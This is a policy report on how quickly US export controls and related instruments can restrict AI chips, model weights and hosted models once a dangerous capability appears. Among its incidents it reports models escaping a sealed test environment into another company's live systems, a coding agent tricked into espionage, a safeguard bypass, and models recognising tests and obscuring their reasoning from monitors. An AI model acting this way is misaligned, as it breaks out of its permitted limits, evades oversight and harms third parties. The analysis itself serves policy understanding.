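# How quickly governments can restrict AI chips, model weights and computing power after a dangerous capability appears

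## What is restricted and where time is lost

Export controls require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses, but only recently to artificial intelligence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces this newer use from October 2022, when the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips bound for China, to June 2026, when it used the same body of law to restrict two AI models that the developer Anthropic already had in service.

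Such controls can also serve as an emergency measure. For example, if a test shows that a new model can break into hospital networks without human help, a government may want to quickly limit who can obtain that ability. Whether it succeeds depends on what it restricts and how long each step takes, from the first observation to the day the restriction takes effect in practice.

### Four things a government can restrict

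A government can restrict access to a hosted model, the model's weights, AI chips, or rented computing power.

Most people use a leading AI model by sending requests over a network to computers that the developer runs, without having a copy of the model themselves. The developer of a hosted model like this can cut off one user or all of them by changing its own systems, so a government that wants to end access only has to instruct one company.

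A hosted model runs on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Even a very large open-weight model can run on one server. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up roughly 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD (2026) loaded them onto a single server with eight of its chips and checked the model's answers on 1,319 mathematics problems. AMD made no claims about speed, but an attacker with one target needs far fewer machines than a company with millions of customers.

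Training a model from scratch takes a large number of chips. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, chips that can match today's largest training run could do only a fifth of the largest run a year from now. A ban on new chips therefore makes it harder to keep up with the leaders, but it does much less to stop someone from repeating an existing result, because data centers have grown too. Lee estimated that, at the end of 2025, a single Microsoft site could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or one in little more than a day.

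The companies that develop AI often don't own the chips they use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this computing power and rent it instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that they were using the equivalent of about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100s respectively at the end of 2025.

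A Chinese firm that cannot import a restricted chip may be able to rent time on the same chip in a Malaysian data center. Lawyers use the term "remote access" for using chips or a model over a network without possessing them. BIS, the US agency in charge, used to advise that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything, since it shipped nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule departs from that view for some large arrangements. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, before June 2026, foreign use of American software over a network had not generally counted as an export either, which raises the same legal question for hosted models. The law therefore covers chips more clearly than online services, even though restrictions on chips take longer to have an effect and a company can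 cut off an online service in a day.

### How an export control works

The main US statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. After its predecessor lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep the system in force (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The 2018 Act has no expiry date, so officials who want to respond to a dangerous AI system can use a standing power without waiting for Congress, although people may dispute how far that power extends.

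The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. It chairs an interagency process that includes the Department of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The State Department handles controls on weapons themselves, and the Treasury handles sanctions.

BIS keeps a list of restricted items, the Commerce Control List, which *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes as the core of BIS's regulations. Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. An American firm that wants to sell a listed AI chip to a customer in Shanghai applies to BIS for a license for that transaction and waits for the answer.

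BIS usually announces in advance how it will judge such applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses a license unless the applicant shows a strong reason for an exception. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, report that the Biden administration adopted this policy for advanced AI chips going to China. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application individually, so the same company might get a license for an ordinary phone chip but not for a data-center chip. A presumption of denial works almost as a ban from the first day, while the effect of case-by-case review is unknown until BIS starts issuing decisions.

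Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* guidance, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* page gives the example of infrared camera technology, which is legally exported to China when it is shared with a Chinese national in the US. A briefing or a site visit can count as a release, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Permanent residents are exempt, but AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals without permanent residency, so a control on a model can apply to the developer's own engineers.

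The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. For example, if a factory in Taiwan uses American equipment to make an AI chip, the US requires a license to sell that chip to a buyer in China, even though the chip never enters the US. Rasser and Wolf concluded that the rule covers every advanced AI chip in the world, because every chip factory uses at least some American equipment.

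*Part 734*, the Bureau of Industry and Security regulation that sets the scope of American export controls, generally excludes unclassified software and technology once someone has made them available to the public without restriction. This leaves a large gap, because model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download are ordinarily no longer subject to the controls and cannot be recalled.

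### Capability events

A capability event is an observation that an AI system can do something dangerous, or that its safeguards have failed, which could prompt a government to act. Woodward and Rogoyski describe several kinds of recent cases.

A test result is the most orderly way for a dangerous capability to come to light. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The model completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the model's weights.

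A failed safeguard is different because it gives users access to a dangerous ability that may already be known. According to reports, the June 2026 order was a response to someone finding a way around the guardrails on Anthropic's models.

A dangerous capability can also come to light through misuse or an accident. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into spying on about thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an accident in which several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had escaped what the company believed was a sealed test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company.

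These events differ in how much warning they give. A test can reveal a dangerous capability before any harm occurs. Misuse means that at least one hostile actor already has the capability, so a restriction can only keep other hostile actors from getting it or take access away from those who have it.

### Four intervals

The time between a capability event and a working restriction divides into four intervals.

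**Event to recognition** runs from the observation until officials who could start a restriction know of it and accept that it is serious. The first observer is often a private company. Anthropic publicly disclosed the espionage campaign on 13 November 2025, about two months after noticing it, though officials may have heard sooner. A capability can exist for months before anyone observes it, and none of the four intervals includes that time.

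**Recognition to decision** ends when someone with legal authority decides on a particular restriction. Disagreement between agencies can lengthen this stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of a split inside the government.

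**Decision to legal effect** ends on the date when a given activity must comply, so it includes any transition period a rule allows after publication. This interval can be very short. BIS released the remote access rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But data centers already serving the customers in question got another 90 days to obtain a license. The interval can also grow after a rule is issued. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS suspended another rule, which extended existing restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, less than two months after issuing it. The suspension came during trade talks with China and moved the effective date to November 2026.

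The stage from **legal effect to practical effect** lasts until the restriction changes what anyone can do. This may take hours for a hosted model, but for chips it depends on the installed base, meaning the chips a country or company already has when the restriction begins.

An invented case shows how the intervals add up. On 1 March 2027, testers at Larkfield, an American developer, find that its newest hosted model can take over a water utility's control systems unaided. The company repeats the test and reports the result to the Commerce Department. Government testers get the same result, and senior officials accept it on 15 March. The agencies then argue for three weeks before settling on two measures on 5 April.

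One is an is-informed letter, a private letter in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a license. Larkfield receives it on 7 April and turns off foreign access the next day. The other is an interim final rule, a regulation that takes legal force before the public has commented on it. BIS publishes the rule on 5 May, and it requires licenses for more types of AI chip after a 30-day transition period. A rival laboratory abroad can buy no more of these chips after 4 June, but it already owns plenty. The shortage does not affect it until 1 March 2028, when it has too few chips to start a larger training run.

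| Step | Foreign access to the hosted model | Foreign purchase of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capability event | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Recognition | 15 March | 15 March |
| Decision | 5 April | 5 April |
| Legal effect | 7 April | 4 June |
| Practical effect | 8 April | 1 March 2028 |
| Total time | 38 days | 366 days |

For access to the model, 35 of the 38 days passed before anyone made a decision. Quicker testing and a shorter argument would have saved weeks, while faster drafting would have saved almost no time. For chips, 271 of the 366 days came after the rule became law, and faster action in Washington would not have removed the chips the rival had already installed. Those chips may be enough to reproduce Larkfield's current model before the shortage begins, in which case the rule would limit the rival's next system but not the capability that prompted the rule.

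### Containment and deterrence

A restriction's containment value is how much it reduces the number of actors who can use or reproduce a dangerous capability. Suppose that forty foreign groups could use Larkfield's model to attack a water system, and that none of them has another way to do it. If the letter shuts out all forty, its containment value is high. But if one of them copies the weights on 25 March, while the agencies are still arguing, the letter stops only thirty-nine. If the thief then posts the weights online, the letter stops only those who lack the hardware to run them, and no later order can undo that. Containment value can therefore fall suddenly, so a three-week delay might make no difference, or it might include the day of the theft.

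Deterrent value is how much the prospect of a restriction discourages an actor from developing, releasing or taking the capability. It depends on whether people expect the restriction to come, whether they expect it to hurt, and whether they expect to have time to prepare. Larkfield's letter may stop the capability from spreading very well and still have deterred nobody, because nobody saw it coming. It might still make the next developer more careful.

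The same delay can therefore affect containment and deterrence differently. A 60-day transition period weakens containment because buyers can stock up on chips. It hardly weakens deterrence if a laboratory is sure the cutoff will come, since one planning three years of work on imported chips loses nearly as much from a cutoff in June as from one in April. A postponement during trade talks can weaken deterrence even if buyers obtain nothing new in the meantime, because they learn that the restriction is negotiable.

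The prospect of a restriction may also speed up the development it was meant to discourage. The United States long kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China pay for their own satellite systems. Critics of the 2022 chip controls expected them to spur China's chip industry in the same way. Rasser and Wolf granted that the controls would strengthen Beijing's wish for independence but doubted that China had the skills, tools and components to achieve it soon.

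## From an observed capability to a decision

In the Larkfield example, the developer itself found the dangerous ability and reported it within two weeks. Real discoveries reach officials by several routes, and the American government had no settled procedure for acting on such discoveries when it restricted the two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Who finds out first

Developers usually see a new ability first because they can test a model before anyone else has it. In an evaluation, testers give the model questions or tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. If it gets too far, the company may add safeguards or postpone the release. Outside evaluators can bring specialist knowledge, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but they depend on the company for access. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI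 Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the company can limit that access or stop using the evaluators.

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The office has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the events below happened under the old name. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with few or no safeguards, so the testers can measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS. NIST lists the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles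 electronic intelligence, among its members, so a worrying result should be able to reach the intelligence services quickly.

CAISI can't do much with a worrying result except pass it on. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days, and the next one resigned within months. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, although the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came out in July.

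CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to find more vulnerabilities. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several that the British institute had found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. American officials could therefore learn about a weakness in an American model from the British institute.

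Outsiders sometimes discover a capability before any of these bodies do. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei launched a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, and a private firm's teardown established that a Chinese factory had made its advanced processor. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an account of that summer by the law firm Spencer Fane. Intelligence services may well learn of some foreign systems earlier than anyone else, but they rarely publish what they know, so it's hard to judge how often this happens.

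The last route is an incident. Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 intrusion and began containing it before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. How soon a government hears of an incident depends partly on reporting law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York law signed in December 2025 sets 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five after a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026), Congress has set no federal deadline, and the state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face.

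### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. By early May the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump then backed away from a draft order that would have given the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats the order as a response to Mythos and similar systems, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order never names Mythos.

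The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark was to include a threshold above which the director of the NSA designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

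In the text, the 30 days end on the day the first trusted partners get the model, although many news reports described them as ending at public release. If a company then limits the model to those partners for a while, officials have longer than a month before the public can use it.

The order also rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. But its general provisions preserve agencies' existing legal powers, including export control. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export control power against Anthropic.

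The 60 days ended on 1 August. Nobody had publicly confirmed a framework by then, and Spencer Fane considers the deadline missed. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been finished on time but gave no details of its contents. Officials took companies through the document the next day but didn't let anyone photograph or scan it, so the companies have been working largely from memory.

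Information about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the government must store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their release version, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to act on the results.

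The framework excludes open models. A lobbyist told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that it was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or for Qwen, the open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. So the process can help officials recognize a new ability sooner in a closed American model if the company cooperates, but it gives them no early look at a Chinese model whose weights anyone will soon be able to download.

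Critics have mostly attacked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a more specific criticism that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centers assess the models. That would add a step, though these centers already have secure facilities and government contracts.

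### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like this process before the framework existed. The company showed officials its plans and the model's abilities before the launch. OpenAI said that, at their request, it started with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, puts the group at about 20. According to the German broadcaster DW, officials were worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software.

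Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI then ran further tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions as they came up. The preview began on 26 June, and general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

Sources disagree about whether the government restricted GPT-5.6. Several outlets wrote that it had cleared the model or given permission, but a White House official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, that "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI went along with the request but said that this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The law firm HSF Kramer questions how voluntary this can be when the Commerce Department has just shown that it can impose export controls overnight. That doubt seems justified, because the request came within two weeks of the order against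 Anthropic, which gave OpenAI good reason to agree.

The request worked well as a way to gain time, but only because the company was willing to wait. It needed no legal drafting and took effect before the public had the model, so no customer lost a service they relied on.

### How long controls have taken to follow events

The table lists seven events and the controls that followed them. People often cite the Huawei phone as a trigger for controls, though it isn't strictly a capability event because it revealed progress in making chips, not a dangerous AI system.

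| Event | What followed | Days between | Evidence that the event was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei launches the Mate 60 Pro, 29 August 2023 | BIS releases wider chip rules, 17 October 2023 | 49 | Timing only; work on the rules had begun earlier |
| DeepSeek releases its R1 model, 20 January 2025 | BIS tells Nvidia that it needs a license to sell its H20 chip to China, 9 April 2025 | 79 | Timing only; officials gave a different reason |
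| Anthropic discloses the AI-run espionage campaign, 13 November 2025 | No export control on any AI model until June 2026 | None followed directly | Not applicable |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Executive order on voluntary review, 2 June 2026 | About two months | Good, though the order doesn't name the model |
| Researchers bypass Fable 5's safeguards, 11 June 2026 | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | 1 | Direct; the Commerce Department cited the bypass |
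| Moonshot announces Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | BIS releases its rule on remote access to chips, 15 November 2026 | 122 | Timing only |
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion, 21 July 2026 | No export control by 5 December 2026 | 137 without one | Not applicable |

Only the Fable 5 bypass is clearly linked to an export control. HSF Kramer says the Commerce Department acted on reports that users could override the model's guardrails, and Spencer Fane also says the bypass prompted the control.

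The two older cases are weaker examples of a capability prompting a restriction than they first appear. The Commerce Department was already considering tighter chip rules in June 2023, two months before the phone went on sale, so the phone can't have started the work, though it may have hardened opinion in Washington. A main purpose of the October rules was to stop Nvidia from selling China chips that it had slowed down just enough to stay legal. The government told Nvidia it was restricting the H20 because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed American officials by coming close to OpenAI's best reasoning model, and it may well have influenced the H20 decision, but it wasn't part of the stated reason.

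The days in the third column understate how long a response takes if officials were already drafting the rule when the event happened. The single day between the Fable 5 bypass and the order is also an understatement, because the White House had already spent weeks discussing what models of this class could do to software. Hogue-Spears notes in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Anthropic had launched the two models only three days before the order. Officials would probably need longer to respond to an unfamiliar kind of danger, such as one in biology.

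Spencer Fane considers the Hugging Face intrusion more serious than the bypass, because the models broke into a real company's systems without anyone telling them to. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release twelve days before the disclosure, so BIS could have tried to restrict foreign access to it. But that would not have addressed the problem, because the intrusion started in OpenAI's own testing and involved no foreign customer. Woodward and Rogoyski classify it as a failure of containment and argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how people run them.

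Officials responded in other ways. On 3 August, 13 days after the disclosure, five senators wrote to the administration asking for its policy on restricting advanced models. In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include shutting down unwanted behavior, notifying the government and confirming containment before AI agents resume work.

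### Why recognition is hard

Officials often have to act on evidence that experts read differently. For example, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was less clear whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. Someone worried about attacks on known but unpatched flaws would take the first result very seriously, while the second suggests a smaller change for defenders looking for unknown ones.

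The argument over the Fable 5 bypass was about whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, the bypass was real but the order did little to contain the threat, since an attacker could have used another model. To settle that question, testers have to run the same task on whatever else attackers could use, which takes time.

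Gradual progress also makes it hard to decide when to act. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. No day in those eighteen months was an obvious time for an official to declare an emergency, because without a threshold fixed beforehand, each new result looks like a modest step up from the last.

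Test results are also a limited guide to what happens outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to get results that show much beyond the test setting. The problem is worse for AI agents, which take many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

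Some models can also tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of this than in the previous model. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hold back an ability, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Testers have tried to compensate for this by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this method is getting less reliable. Recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to do so. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace reading the reasoning yet.

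Even with better tests, it would remain unclear who should act on the results. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but its findings had little influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In such a system, the time between recognizing a dangerous capability and deciding what to do depends more on who can reach the president than on how strong the evidence is.

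### What would have to be ready beforehand

Zhang and colleagues propose settling much of this in advance. Their paper, first titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, starts from Chinese emergency law, which divides a response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. They want regulators to require each leading developer to keep a frontier safety policy. The policy would state which dangerous abilities the company will test for and how often, what result crosses a threshold, and which safeguards the company will then apply.

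A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already works roughly this way. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line", such as by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can lead to limits on further development or release. Under the European code of practice, developers define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when one of theirs might exceed it. A government with that estimate could start drafting a restriction months before it needed one.

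Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An export control imposed after a dangerous capability appears is more like a fire escape, and their approach is less useful for that. A company's promise to add safeguards at a threshold doesn't establish when BIS should send a letter, or to whom. The senators' letter of 3 August comes closer to listing what the government itself would need. They asked what standards determine that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which agencies decide and under what legal authority, and how a company can challenge the result. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated bypass from an ability that poses an unacceptable risk. If the administration answered these questions in advance, the next dispute could be about the facts of the case.

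Companies would have to prepare as well. Anthropic shut its two models down for everyone in June because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. If a developer can already separate users by country and level of vetting, the government can restrict only some of them and has less reason to hesitate.

There is disagreement about whether to publish the thresholds. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below them, and a detailed public benchmark might show attackers which abilities matter most. But companies can't prepare for a test they know nothing about. Hogue-Spears argues that published requirements help prepared firms move faster, and points out that Baidu released its chatbot 16 days after China's rules for such services took effect in 2023. The comparison is limited because those rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and a political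 filter is much easier to specify than a dangerous cyber ability.

The American government has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. They have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor might spot a dangerous ability sooner than officials would, but only an agency with legal authority can order a company to restrict it.

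## Legal instruments and how soon they take effect

Once officials decide to restrict a dangerous AI system, they can use at least eight legal instruments under American law. The table lists them roughly from fastest to slowest, counting the time officials usually need to prepare and agree on each one.

| Instrument | What it does | Who must agree | Earliest legal effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
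| Is-informed letter | Tells one company that it needs a license for named items, users or uses | One senior official | Immediately, even by word of mouth | Until BIS withdraws it |
| Temporary denial order | Bars a person or company from dealing in items under US export controls | One assistant secretary | The day of the order | Up to 180 days, renewable |
| Interim control on an emerging technology | Requires licenses for a technology that agencies have identified as essential to national security | Several departments, then the commerce secretary | Immediately, but only after a public comment period on identifying the technology | No fixed limit |
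| 0Y521 classification | Puts an unlisted item on the control list temporarily | Commerce, with Defense and State | The day of publication | One year, extendable |
| Entity List addition | Requires licenses for exports to a named foreign company | A majority of a committee of four or five departments | The day the notice becomes public | Until the committee votes unanimously to remove the company |
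| Interim final rule | Changes the regulations for every exporter | Commerce, after review by other agencies | The day the rule becomes public | Until BIS changes it |
| Emergency economic powers | Let the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency | The president | The day of the order | One year, renewable |
| New statute | Restricts something directly or gives agencies new powers | House, Senate and president | The day the president signs it | Until Congress repeals it |

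Nearly all of these legal instruments can take effect on the day officials issue them, but they differ in how much work and agreement must come first.

### Letters and orders against one company

An is-informed letter is quick because it takes only one official. Under BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), the part of the export regulations on dangerous users and uses, the deputy assistant secretary for export administration can give the notice orally and then has two working days to confirm it in writing. The company must comply at once and needs a license even to complete a shipment already on its way. Rules usually give companies more leeway. WilmerHale notes that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power allowed 30 days for shipments in transit to arrive.

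To send a letter, the official must find an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for a purpose listed in the regulations. The listed purposes include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, military intelligence and certain supercomputers.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick himself signed the 12 June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which required a license before any foreign person anywhere could have the company's Mythos and Fable models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. There is a separate dispute over whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

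Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the procedure before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026, testifying that the Anthropic letter went through no interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but BIS can send the letter that imposes a license requirement without their formal approval. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of the models, Kessler said such assessments were CAISI's job.

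A restriction is much easier to impose than to escape. One department can create a license requirement in a day, but a company applying for a license has to satisfy four departments. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) and a critic of Kessler, wrote that applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. But Anthropic got partial relief after about two and a half weeks of negotiation.

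A temporary denial order is harsher than a letter but harder to use. Under BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, the assistant secretary for export enforcement can issue one without first hearing from the company, and it can take away all the company's export privileges. But BIS must show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation of export rules. Giving foreigners access to a model that nobody has restricted yet doesn't violate those rules, so BIS can't use this kind of order against a newly discovered capability.

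A denial order works better as a backup. If Larkfield, the invented developer, ignored the letter it had received and kept serving foreign customers, a denial order could stop it from exporting anything. Larkfield could appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who would have ten working days to make a recommendation. The head of BIS would then have five working days to decide. The order would stay in force during the appeal.

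### Controls designed for new technology

Congress expected new technology to appear faster than BIS could add it to the control list. The 2018 Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires the president to run a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It then lets the commerce secretary control such a technology through interim measures, which may include simply informing a person that they need a license.

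This power would be fast against a dangerous AI model only if the agencies had identified the right kind of model before one appeared. Identifying a technology is slow because the U.S. Code requires a notice and comment period. BIS first asked the public about emerging technologies in November 2018, and that proceeding was still pending in August 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Launches the "Foundational Technologies" Advance Notice* (2020). Cremean found that BIS remained slow to list AI itself over the next few years and mostly restricted the hardware that runs it.

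The 0Y521 classification avoids this problem. BIS created it in 2012 as a holding category for items that deserve control but have no entry on the control list. Commerce, with the agreement of Defense and State, must find that the item gives a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. The classification lasts a year, and BIS can extend it while the United States asks other countries to adopt the same control.

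BIS used this category for AI in January 2020, when it restricted software for training neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images. The control took effect the day BIS published it and covered every destination except Canada. A classification like this binds every exporter of the item, so it may suit a dangerous capability that several companies could build. But it has to describe the item, and "software that can attack a water system" is much harder to define than software for reading satellite images.

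### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies that need a license to receive American items. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. Under the BIS regulations, any member can propose a company, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless everyone agrees to wait. Adding a company takes a majority vote. A department that loses the vote can appeal through two higher committees and then to the president.

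On paper, a listing could take about a month. It binds everyone who sells to the listed company, which makes it useful against a known buyer, such as a firm that has stolen model weights. It is less useful when many buyers want the same capability, or when the listed firm can buy through a new shell company.

Recently, whether a listing takes effect has depended less on the committee's vote than on whether anyone publishes the result. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved more than 100 companies the year before, including DeepSeek, but that none had appeared on the list. People familiar with the matter said Kessler wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. BIS added 465 entries in 2023, according to Warren's letter. It added none for more than a year after 9 October 2025.

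The gap ended in late November 2026, when the US blacklisted seven companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud business that rents out Nvidia chips. The listing took effect as soon as the notice went on public inspection, before its formal publication on 25 November, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). US authorities had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that one of the seven companies is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which calls its inclusion a mistake.

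### Why export rules can skip public comment

Most American agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing a final rule. This process often takes a year or more, but Congress exempted export controls from it in the 2018 Act. Under the U.S. Code, the president must notify one committee in each house of Congress before changing the export regulations and explain the reasons for the change, but the law sets no minimum notice period.

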